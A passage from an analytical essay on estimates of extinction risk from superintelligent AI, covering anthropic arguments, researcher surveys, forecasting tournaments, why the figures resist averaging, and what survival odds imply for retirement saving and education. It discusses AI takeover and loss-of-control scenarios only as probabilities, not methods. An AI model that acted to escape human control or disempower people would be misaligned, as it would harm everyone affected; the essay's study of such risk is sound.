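An estimate of s based on how machines behave can thus change enormously or not at all, depending on a disputed rule about what people can infer from their own existence. Someone who is unsure of the rule can give the doomsday argument some weight. For example, a person who puts the chance of a short future at 20 percent, and the chance that the argument is sound at 10 percent, should raise the first figure to about 28 percent.

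### Whether this time is too special to be true

If a superintelligence will soon settle humanity's future permanently, the present may be the most important time in history. Parfit called such a time the "hinge of history". In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) argues that living at such a time is too improbable to believe without extraordinary evidence. He measures a person's influence as the good they could expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly instead of investing them for later.

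His first argument again treats people as random samples. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance that any given person is among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million. To raise this to 1 in 10, someone would need evidence about ten million times as likely if the person is in that group as if they are not. By comparison, a randomized trial result that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance is only about three times as likely if the claim being tested is true as if it is false.

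MacAskill also finds the claim that we live at the most important time ever "fishy". Every order of a shuffled pack of cards is equally improbable, but someone who deals every suit in perfect order should suspect that nobody shuffled the pack. Similarly, people who conclude that their own time is the most important should suspect a mistake in their reasoning. They notice events around them more easily than distant ones, and those who want action on extinction have a motive to exaggerate the danger. MacAskill quotes Li Si, who told his ruler in ancient China that theirs was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

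Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that MacAskill has changed Parfit's claim. MacAskill's version assumes that a vast number of people will follow us, whereas Parfit thought our time was decisive because humanity might not survive it. If the number of people to come is uncertain, the right starting probability is the average of 1/N, where N is that number in millions. This can be far higher than 1 divided by the average of N. For instance, a 10 percent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last gives at least 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, however many people there would be if it is not the last.

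Toby Ord proposed a different starting probability, a Jeffreys prior, which makes early people more likely to be the most influential. MacAskill rejects it, partly because it would have led people to expect that the most influential humans were already dead. He prefers to treat the advantages of living early as evidence and argue for each one.

MacAskill thinks the best of these advantages is that growth is now unusually fast and can't continue for long. If the economy grew by even 2 percent a year for 10,000 years, there would be 10¹⁹ economies the size of today's for every atom in the galaxy. He grants that someone who sees only a 10 percent chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth should see at least a 10 percent chance that it falls in the present 10,000 years.

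Dividing that evenly among a hundred centuries gives this one a chance of 1 in 1,000. Evidence with a factor of 100 would then raise the probability to about 9 percent, and a factor of 1,000 would raise it to 50 percent. These factors are still large, but far smaller than ten million. In 2020 MacAskill fairly complained that the case for such a century consisted of informal arguments without data. By 2026 researchers had begun to measure how much AI speeds up AI research, although the central estimate by Cunningham and colleagues fell short of a self-sustaining acceleration.

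MacAskill's second argument is that influence has been growing along with knowledge, so later people will probably be more influential. An educated European in 1600 could do nothing about asteroids and had never heard of most of the dangers that matter today. Mogensen points out that this argument implies that people alive now are the most influential so far, which is improbable on MacAskill's own method. If at least 100 billion people have lived, the chance of being among the million most influential is at most 1 in 100,000.

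Even if MacAskill is right, a Singularity could still be coming. People might live through one without being able to change its outcome, in which case they wouldn't be influential in his sense. His argument is a reason to demand better evidence before adopting a high value of p, but it gives no reason to change s because it doesn't show what a superintelligence would do to people.

In a 2019 paper, Mogensen argues that the same improbability is a reason for pessimism. Suppose that 10 billion people live through the dangerous period, and that only they have much influence over humanity's survival. They would make up 10 percent of everyone who ever lives if the total is 100 billion, but 0.01 percent if it is 100 trillion. Learning that one is among them therefore favours the smaller total by 1,000 to 1. Mogensen adds that the self-indication assumption can't offset this, because the evidence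 from one's place and time already cancels that assumption's effect.

One answer is to suppose that the danger never ends, so that people now alive aren't special. But at a risk of 15 percent a century, humanity would have less than an even chance of lasting another 450 years. Mogensen leans towards another answer, that people have almost no power over the long-run future. This answer would contradict Amodei's view that the chance of disaster depends on what developers and governments do.

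Mogensen seems to count the same evidence twice, so perhaps neither answer is necessary. In his example, the same 10 billion people are important whichever total population is correct. The chance of being any particular one of them is 1,000 times as high in the smaller population, and this factor already includes both when that person lives and how important they are. The self-indication assumption cancels this factor, just as it cancels the evidence from birth rank, so someone who accepts that assumption can keep whatever value of s the evidence about machines supports.

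## What researchers and forecasters estimate, and how far the numbers can be trusted

In the early 1970s Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, asked 67 computer scientists about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. Müller and Bostrom (2016) report in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that about half of those who answered thought the risk negligible, most of the others thought it substantial, and a few thought it overwhelming. Respondents to later surveys have given probabilities, but their answers are still about as far apart.

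### Surveys and a tournament

In a survey in 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked people to assume that machines would one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and to divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The 170 respondents gave the worst outcome 18 percent on average.

Within that average, people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence gave 24 percent, while a group drawn from the 100 most cited AI researchers gave 8 percent and members of a Greek AI association gave 6 percent. The conference-goers were more willing to answer, partly because they knew Müller and Bostrom, who had organized or hosted the events, and they supplied 72 of the 170 answers. Weighting the four groups equally would have given an average of 14 percent.

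The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that has questioned researchers who have published at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) had 2,778 participants. The main question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of the 1,321 answers was 5 percent. The mean was higher, at 16.2 percent, because a minority gave very high figures.

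AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median had risen to 10 percent and the mean to 18.3 percent. Opinion shifted less than the doubling of the median suggests. The mean rose by only two points, and because people tend to answer in round numbers, a few different answers can move the median a long way. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51 percent of researchers gave 10 percent or more. If two or three in a hundred had said 5 instead, the median would have fallen below 10 again.

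These answers are also nearly two years old. In December 2024, 34 percent of the researchers preferred faster AI progress over the next five years and 34 percent preferred slower. In November 2026, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of respondents to a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. The two surveys may have had different respondents and questions, but opinion has probably changed.

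In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events such as elections and wars. Participants made forecasts alone, then argued in teams for months, with prizes for persuasive reasoning. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI this century as about 3 percent, but that was the median among the AI experts. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 percent.

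The institute now runs a standing panel of experts and forecasters. In late spring 2026 it asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity, a threshold far short of extinction. A Bloomberg explainer, published in Greek by Insider.gr, calls the institute's polls the best attempt so far to answer whether AI will kill everyone. The explainer's own answer is "probably not", though it describes the odds as worryingly high.

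### What people said in the autumn of 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment science, publicly agreed. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports that he put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. In a follow-up quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he called the risk from present models low and said he worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, so his estimate is mostly about a Singularity.

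Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone, potentially within a decade, "doesn't seem unreasonable to me", according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He gave no new numerical estimate.

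The nonprofit Palisade Research then published interviews with twelve current and former employees of the leading AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the series, says that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss if somebody builds a superintelligence. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk at 10 percent or more, which he called an absurdly high number. Klainerman, by contrast, thinks it is irresponsible to predict that AGI will soon kill everyone.

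The table lists these figures and Nate Soares's alongside the surveys. It also includes two surveys of people with an unusual interest in the subject or a different idea of catastrophe.

| Who, and when | Answers | Outcome | By when | Assumes powerful AI? | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four groups of AI experts, 2012–13 | 170 of 549 | Existential catastrophe | Long run | Yes | Mean 18% |
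| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Some of the 80 experts | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | No | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | 89 took part | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | No | Median 0.38% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 1,321 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No limit | No | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | 1,580 analysed; about 10% of those invited replied | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No limit | No | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
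| Experts on AI risks, late 2025 | 272 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or vast damage to democracy or privacy | 2030 | No | Above 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of risk |
| People at a meeting on existential risk, February 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | No | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Hinton, autumn 2026 | 1 | Everyone killed | About ten years | Not stated | 10% "doesn't seem unreasonable" |
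| Hubinger, September 2026 | 1 | Everyone killed | Ten years | Not stated | Over 10% |
| Nanda, autumn 2026 | 1 | Extinction | Not stated | Not stated | At least 10% |
| Irving, October 2026 | 1 | Extinction | Not stated | Yes | About 50% |
| Soares | 1 | Ruin | Our lifetimes | No | Over 90% |

### Why the figures can't be averaged

The same percentage can refer to very different events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the study of 272 experts in the table, counts $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe. Hurricane Katrina cost more than that, so one bad cyberattack could count without killing anybody. NDTV reports the study's 10 percent a few lines after Hinton's 10 percent. A reader could easily take the study as support for Hinton's figure, though his was for the death of everyone on Earth.

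Different time limits cause a similar problem. Hubinger's figure for ten years is more than three times as high as the tournament experts' figure for the rest of the century. If the danger he has in mind recurred at the same level every decade until 2100, the total risk would be about 54 percent. If it is a transition risk that people face only once, in the next few years, the total might be barely more than 10 percent. Forecasters therefore have to decide whether the danger recurs before they can convert a ten-year figure into one for the century.

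Journalists sometimes change the time limit by accident. The summary of the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) says that Anthropic's researchers see a chance of more than 10 percent "this decade". The article itself correctly quotes Hubinger as saying "within the next decade", which allows ten years instead of about four.

Lists of famous people's estimates also leave out the conditions attached to them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) prints such a list, though it warns that definitions and assumptions vary. It lists Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy, at 50 percent. In 2022, Karnofsky wrote about a scenario in which powerful AI arrives very soon, and said he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover in that scenario below 10 percent or above 90 percent. He was objecting to confidence on either side,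 not estimating the chance at one half.

Small changes of wording also affect the answers. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some researchers a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. The main question covered any such disaster caused by AI advances, so answers to the narrower one should have been no higher. But their median was 10 percent, compared with 5 percent for the main question. A third group, asked only about the next hundred years, gave a median of 5 percent. Naming a cause probably raised the estimates by making the disaster easier to imagine.

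The framing of the question had an even bigger effect on the researchers' predictions about AI progress. In the 2024 survey, they gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Doing every task should include doing every job, so these answers can't both be well considered.

Because people disagree about what counts as "rapid" progress, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel to predict what share of the panel would later choose that description. The average prediction was 23 percent. According to the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported this figure as the probability of rapid progress and corrected it after readers complained. The average would also be 23 percent if every expert were certain that 23 percent of the panel would choose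 "rapid" and 77 percent would choose something slower, in which case they would all be sure that the majority would not choose "rapid".

### Who answers

Only about one in ten of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied, and 51 percent of those gave a figure of 10 percent or more. Among everyone invited, that share could be anywhere from about 5 percent, if all the others would have given lower figures, to about 95 percent, if none would have. Neither extreme is likely, but the reply rate alone doesn't rule them out. Portfolio notes that people at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts took its list.

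Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that the 2023 survey, by asking researchers about extinction in this way, promotes the worry it is meant to measure. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that people have misunderstood the method and think it weaker than it is, partly because the group had described it too briefly. In a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers cited by Portfolio, only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. This is consistent with the surveys, since someone who gives extinction a 5 percent chance may worry more about fake videos or unemployment. But it does show that most researchers don't think about extinction much, and some may have produced their survey figure in a few seconds.

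Estimates are much higher among people who have chosen to think about the subject. The 59 people at the meeting on existential risk gave a median of 25 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked attendees of an event at Harvard a version of the AI Impacts question, and their median answer before the event was between 40 and 60 percent. The study attributes the difference partly to who chose to attend and partly to an added phrase asking people to imagine AI development going ahead unimpeded.

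Palisade admits its twelve interviews are not a representative sample either. It found people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree, and many came from safety teams. Samuel Marks, another researcher at Anthropic, wrote that concern there generally rises with seniority, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. In the same article, the computer scientist Wendy Hall suspects some of the talk could be "PR and marketing" as Anthropic and OpenAI prepare to sell shares to the public. Coxon denies this and says senior people sound calmer in the press than in private. His claim about private conversations is hard to check, but marketing is an unlikely explanation for a researcher's decision to resign and accuse his employer of recklessness.

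*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) posed the 2023 survey question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The models' agreement with the human median is not independent evidence about the risk, because they were trained on text that includes plenty of discussion of P(doom) and perhaps the surveys themselves.

Choosing how to average estimates is a problem even when everyone has answered the same question. If one expert says 0.1 percent and another says 50 percent, the ordinary average is about 25 percent. Forecasters often average the odds on a logarithmic scale instead, which treats a move from 0.1 to 1 percent as a large change. This gives about 3 percent, but neither expert believes either average. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Richard Hanania points out that laypeople face the same difficulty, since a quarter of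 the researchers in the 2024 survey gave 1 percent or less and a quarter gave 25 percent or more, leaving no consensus to trust.

### When the two camps argued at length

The tournament's months of debate did not close the gap between experts and superforecasters. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, who spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for the questions that divided them. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.1 to 0.12 percent. The gap remained large, which suggests that unfamiliarity with each other's arguments was not the only reason they disagreed.

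Both groups thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important work by 2100. This isn't quite a Singularity, but it is close enough to show that the groups hardly differed about p. Dividing each group's risk by its probability of powerful AI, then subtracting the result from one, gives a rough value for s of 77 percent or more among the worried and about 99.9 percent among the sceptics. Both groups therefore expected AI this powerful and thought humanity more likely than not to survive it.

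The sceptics gave AI a 30 percent chance of causing some very bad outcome, including extinction, within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave it 40 percent. Much of their disagreement about this century was therefore over how quickly powerful machines would change the world and how much time people would have to respond.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) reach a similar conclusion by a different method in *Why They Disagree*, first released in December 2025. They used several language models to split the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into five kinds of premise: facts about the present, forecasts, causal claims, definitions, and values. The researchers then paired optimistic and pessimistic arguments and looked for premises that couldn't both be true.

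Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic and 87 were optimistic. The two sides rarely disagreed about present facts, and hardly anyone disagreed about whether extinction would be bad. They differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that countermeasures have always followed new technologies, and that advances spread too quickly for anyone to gain a decisive lead. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, argued that keeping a superintelligence safe forever is like building a perpetual motion machine, because its software would need to stay free of errors for a century or more with no second chance. They largely agreed about current AI but disagreed about how fast it would improve and whether people could recover from its failures. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists LeCun's estimate of the risk as below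 0.01 percent and Yampolskiy's as 99.9 percent.

The study is limited because podcast guests are not a sample of experts, and people may argue in public from premises that didn't persuade them in private. About three quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise, which the models had to infer. Two people checked the arguments of thirty speakers. Still, the result fits what happened when the 22 forecasters argued face to face. It is also somewhat hopeful, because evidence can settle a dispute about causes and forecasts but not one about values. Unfortunately, the evidence needed to settle this dispute includes how a superintelligence behaves.

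### Whether the numbers should guide policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in 2024 that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. In their view, a government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification that even people who start out sceptical could accept. They consider three ways to justify a probability and think all three fail for extinction from AI.

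An insurer can calculate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier journeys. This method requires a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one, and there are no past superintelligences. Astronomers can calculate the risk from an asteroid that has never struck because they have an accepted theory of how asteroids move, but no such theory exists of how advanced AI will behave. Forecasters must therefore rely on personal judgment, which people might reasonably trust if the forecaster had a good record on similar questions.

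But such a track record is almost impossible to build for rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction this century a 1 percent chance and another gives it 0.01 percent. If humanity survives to 2100, their scores will barely differ, because one gave survival 99 percent and the other 99.99 percent. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to score them. Skill at predicting elections may not carry over to extinction, because a forecaster who is well calibrated on events that happen one time in five can still be wrong by a factor of a hundred about events that may never happen.

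The tournament has provided some evidence on shorter-term questions. One was whether an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent, and it happened in July 2025. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, the superforecasters by more. This is a reason to set p somewhat higher than they did. It is much weaker evidence about s, because someone who misjudges when machines will solve hard geometry problems may still be right about what they will do to people.

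One reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a decision made without a probability estimate still implies one. Suppose a homeowner refuses to pay $300 a year to insure a $300,000 house against fire. If only the money matters, the refusal makes sense only if the risk of the house burning down is below about 1 in 1,000 a year, even if the owner has never estimated it. Likewise, a government that allows or forbids companies to build superintelligence is acting as if the risk were below or above some threshold. *The AI Risk Spectrum* therefore defends subjective estimates as useful for setting priorities, even though nobody has access to an objective probability.

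The reply is right that officials can't avoid making a judgment. But the homeowner's choice shows only that the risk seems to be below 1 in 1,000, not whether it is 1 in 2,000 or 1 in a million. That is often enough to make a decision. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) base part of their case on a survey figure. They write that a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable, and add that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. If that comparison is sound, their argument would be nearly as strong if the chance were 2 percent. A reader of Hanania's essay likewise says that chances of 2 and 17 percent call for similar policies.

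Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest against policies that make sense if the risk is 10 percent but not if it is 1 percent, because surveys can't establish which figure is closer to the truth. They prefer measures that help across a wide range of estimates, including very low ones. Their objection also applies to reassuring numbers. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent has no better reference class or theory behind it than Hubinger's 10 percent, so nobody can consistently dismiss Hubinger's estimate and cite the superforecasters' as evidence of safety.

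A second reader of Hanania's essay points out another problem with using low figures to argue against regulation. A forecaster may give a low figure because they expect governments to step in before things get too dangerous. Suppose the risk is 20 percent without regulation and 2 percent with it, and the forecaster is 90 percent sure that regulation will come. The forecast is then 3.8 percent. If a government decided from this figure that regulation was unnecessary, the risk would rise to 20 percent.

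### What a careful reader can take from the table

Most of the surveys didn't ask for s, but their results limit what it can be. The median researcher in 2024 gave a total risk of 10 percent. Someone who gives that figure and thinks a Singularity is 50 percent likely must put s at 80 percent or higher. If p is 90 percent, s must be at least 89 percent. These are minimums because the 10 percent also includes disempowerment, which people might live through, and AI disasters that don't require a Singularity. This person could think survival less likely than not in a Singularity only if p were below 20 percent. The typical researcher therefore either expects humanity to survive a Singularity or doesn't expect one.

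Anyone who thinks a Singularity would almost certainly kill everyone disagrees with most respondents to these surveys, including most of those who are worried. So does anyone who puts the risk at one in ten thousand. Either could still be right, because the median researcher has no special knowledge of superintelligence and may have spent very little time on the question. But a reader who can't judge the technical arguments has no obvious reason to side with either extreme.

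In 2024 Hinton said that his own impression of the risk was above 50 percent, but that he lowered his estimate to 10 to 20 percent after considering what others thought. He can reasonably act on the lower figure, but it is less useful for combining expert opinions because it already partly reflects other people's answers, and averaging it with theirs counts those answers twice.

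## What a survival estimate means for personal plans

Steven Adler, a researcher at OpenAI, announced in January 2025 that he had left the company. He wrote that he couldn't think about where to raise a family, or how much to save for retirement, without wondering whether humanity would "even make it to that point", as Fortune (2025) reported. A P(doom) alone isn't enough to decide either. Someone saving for a pension needs to know how likely they are to be alive at 65, and a parent needs to know how likely a child is to grow up.

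### From one figure to a survival curve

Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction over the next ten years at 50 percent. Their chance of being alive in year 30 depends on whether the danger continues after year 10. If the danger comes only from a transition that is over by then, the chance stays at 50 percent. If the danger continues at the same rate, about 6.7 percent a year, the chance falls to 12.5 percent. These figures ignore ordinary deaths.

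| Years from now | Chance of survival if the danger ends after ten years | Chance of survival if the hazard rate continues |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 50% | 25% |
| 30 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 50 | 50% | 3% |

If the hazard rate is constant, a risk of r over n years leaves a chance of (1 − r)^(t/n) of surviving t years. A 99.9 percent risk over a century is therefore almost the same as a 50 percent risk per decade, which leaves one chance in 1,024 of surviving ten decades. On either estimate, someone who plans to retire in thirty years has about a 13 percent chance of surviving until then.

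The danger may also be years away. Someone who expects a Singularity in 2045, with an even chance that it kills everyone, should plan for 2040 almost normally and discount only plans for after 2045.

### How much to save

A simple model shows how the chance of reaching retirement should affect saving. A person earns an income in the first period and nothing in the second, and savings earn no interest. In this model s is the person's chance of reaching the second period, whether or not a Singularity happens. If they save a share x of their income, they want to make this as large as possible:

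u(1 − x) + s·u(x)

u measures how well off a person is at a given level of spending. With logarithmic utility, each doubling of spending adds the same amount to u, so an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who spends twice as much. The last dollar spent is then worth 1/(1 − x) now and s/x later. These are equal under the best plan, which gives x = s/(1 + s).

Many people fear poverty more than logarithmic utility implies. Economists use a number called relative risk aversion to measure how quickly an extra dollar loses value as spending rises. It is 1 for logarithmic utility. If it is 3, an extra dollar is worth eight times as much to someone who spends half as much, and the cube root of s replaces s in the formula.

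| Chance of reaching retirement (s) | Share saved, logarithmic utility | Share saved, risk aversion of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% | 44% |
| 10% | 9% | 32% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 9% |

The last row differs so much because a dollar saved for a retirement that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening must be 1,000 times as useful then as it is today to be worth saving. With logarithmic utility, a dollar is that useful only to a retiree who lives on a thousandth of what they used to spend. With a risk aversion of 3, living on a tenth is enough, since 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000, so the worker saves one dollar for every ten they spend.

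The percentages are too high for real life, where retirement is usually shorter than work and savings earn a return. How far they fall from the first row is more informative. A person with a 50 percent chance of reaching retirement should save between two thirds and nine tenths of what they would otherwise save, which is more than one might guess.

*How much money should we be saving for retirement*, a draft on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a simpler rule, which is to save X percent of what you normally would if there is an X percent chance that transformative AI will not arrive before you retire. Its author suspected that the right amount was somewhat higher, and the model also gives a higher amount. A commenter on *Rational retirement plans* likewise thought that expecting superintelligence soon was a reason to save less, but probably not to stop, because reaching old age with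 no savings "sucks pretty badly".

Stopping saving altogether can still make sense for someone with another source of support. Suppose a state pension will pay a tenth of the person's working income. They should then save nothing if they have logarithmic utility and a 10 percent chance of reaching retirement, or a risk aversion of 3 and a 0.1 percent chance.

### Abundance and lost wages

The two outcomes considered so far are that the person dies or has an ordinary retirement. A third possibility is that people survive a Singularity and it makes savings matter much less or much more.

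Elon Musk expects personal plans such as retirement saving to matter less. "Don't worry about squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years," he said on a podcast in January 2026. "It won't matter." *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he thinks AI and robots will produce so much that everyone can have whatever they want. Gizmodo's *World's Richest Man Says Don't Bother Saving for Retirement* also quotes him as saying "we're in the singularity."

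In the model, abundance has the same effect on saving as death, because a saved dollar does its owner almost no good in either case. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20 percent, abundance at 30 percent and an ordinary retirement at 50 percent should save as much as someone who puts extinction and an ordinary retirement at 50 percent each. So we can't tell from a small pension whether its owner expects abundance or extinction.

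Musk's advice makes sense only if savers can be nearly certain that the abundance will come and that it will reach them. Olivia Mitchell, of the Wharton School's pension research centre, objected that greater wealth from AI doesn't guarantee everyone a share, according to Dagens PS's *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen*. Musk admits to being more optimistic than most people, and unlike those who take his advice, he doesn't risk being short of money at 70 if he is wrong.

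People might also survive a Singularity but lose their wages. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) observes that when a machine takes over a job, the wage goes to whoever controls the machine. In the main version of his model, a household that is 10 percent richer than another when this happens gets 10 percent more of the income from AI labour. Every household therefore has a reason to save more beforehand, but because they all do, they consume less without gaining on one another. Maresca leaves out extinction, so people using his result to plan their savings also have to consider the risk that they won't live to use the money.

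A small change to the saving model shows which effect is likely to be larger. Suppose the second period is the person's fifties instead of retirement, with the same wage as before, and utility is logarithmic. If that wage is certain, they have no reason to save for it. If there is a 20 percent chance that AI takes away the wage and nothing replaces it, they should save 27 percent of their present income. Adding a 15 percent chance that everyone dies, which reduces the chance of an ordinary wage to 65 percent, lowers this to 25 percent. The risk of extinction makes little difference because the saver mainly wants to avoid having nothing to live on. *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?* (Todd, 2024) also recommends large savings as a buffer against a collapse in wages.

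How people invest their savings also matters. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) considers households that own shares in AI companies, which would pay well in futures where their other income shrinks. The shares work like insurance, but the protection is incomplete because ordinary households can't buy shares in privately owned AI companies, and it pays nothing if everyone dies.

*Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, advises readers in their thirties or younger to take the family trip to Italy now, because if AGI goes well they will be richer and the money will add less to their lives, and if it goes badly they may be dead. One commenter there objected that they would rather keep $1,000 if it might become $1 million by 2040, which would take growth of about 64 percent a year for fourteen years. The post's author replied that most people have no investment with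 an expected return anywhere near that, after accounting for possible catastrophes and government redistribution of the gains.

Even if such returns were certain, they would not be a good reason for most people to save more. With logarithmic utility, the best share to save is the same whatever the return. With a risk aversion of 3 and an even chance of survival, someone who could multiply their money by 1,000 should save less than 1 percent of their income, because even that would make them rich. The reader's argument applies only to someone who would keep finding uses for money however much they had, such as buying the fractions of galaxies the reader mentions.

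### What six researchers do with their own money

In November 2026 Business Insider asked six people who work on AI safety how likely they thought a catastrophe was and what they were doing about retirement. Mint, an Indian business newspaper, summarized the answers in English, and Ημέρα's *Σύνταξη ή Αποκάλυψη;* (2026) gives a fuller account in Greek. The third column below is a rough calculation from their estimates, again ignoring deaths from ordinary causes.

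| Researcher | Estimate | Chance of surviving 30 years | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% risk of extinction over a century, unless humanity changes course | 13% at a constant hazard rate, 0.1% if all the danger comes early | Pays as much as he can into his pension |
| Nate Soares | Over 50% risk of extinction within ten years | Under 13% if the hazard rate continues, under 50% if it doesn't | Has paid in nothing for about ten years |
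| David Krueger | Over 50% risk of extinction, possibly within five years | Under 2% if the hazard rate continues, under 50% if it doesn't | Spends no time on retirement planning |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | About 70% risk of catastrophe or extinction in his lifetime, mostly in 2 to 20 years | Somewhat over 30% | Plans for retirement much as he otherwise would |
| Adam Gleave | 15% risk of catastrophe or extinction over several decades | About 85% | Saves more than before |
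| Andreas Kirsch | Gives no figure for extinction, but thinks it possible | Unknown | Has not changed his plans |

Mowshowitz and Gleave include catastrophes that some people would survive, so their chances of being alive may be higher than the table shows.

Survival estimates don't predict very well how much people save. Yampolskiy and Soares have almost the same hazard rate if Yampolskiy's risk is spread evenly over the century, yet Yampolskiy saves the maximum and Soares saves nothing. Yampolskiy explained that even a 99.9 percent risk leaves a 0.1 percent chance of survival, and that he would prefer not to be poor if he survives. Someone with a risk aversion of 3 would reason the same way. Yampolskiy is also paid well enough to fill his pension without giving up much. He may be too pessimistic in applying the 0.1 percent to his own retirement, since it is his estimate of humanity's chance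 of lasting a hundred years.

Soares left Google about a decade ago and still has the retirement account from his job there. "I do not save for retirement right now," he told the chief executive of The Atlantic in October, according to another report in Mint. If his chance of reaching retirement is around 10 percent, the model implies that he should save something, unless the old account is enough or he has better uses for the money. Surviving the past decade doesn't show that he was wrong about the risk, but if he was, he has already missed about ten years of saving for retirement.

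Gleave's reasoning is closest to the model that includes lost wages. He fears that superintelligent AI will eliminate jobs, so he saves more and has invested in computing companies such as CoreWeave and Micron. He keeps about half of his portfolio in global index funds. If AI turns out not to matter much, he expects to lose money on the computing shares but to have many years of wages to make up the loss.

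The six people a journalist chose show that believing in a high P(doom) doesn't have to stop someone from saving, though they are a small and unusual sample, and most of them could probably earn high salaries if they needed to. Critics often ask people who think humanity is doomed why they are saving for retirement, and *You can't really bet on doom* discusses this challenge. Yampolskiy's answer is good, and so is Mowshowitz's, that he might well live to need the money and that having it gives his family security in the meantime.

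### Careers and education

A long education is another form of saving. The student gives up income now and gets it back over the following decades, so how the risk is spread over time matters here too.

Suppose a four-year degree raises pay by 30 percent for the next forty years. Ignoring fees and interest, it costs four years' wages and brings in twelve. With a 50 percent risk of extinction over the first ten years, the expected cost falls to 3.5 years' wages, because the student might not have lived to earn all four. If the risk then ends, the expected gain is 6.2 years' wages and the degree is still worthwhile. If the risk continues at the same rate, the expected gain is only 3.1 years' wages and the student would do better to start work. If machines make the degree worthless by year 10, the expected gain is only about one year's wages, even if the extinction risk ends then.

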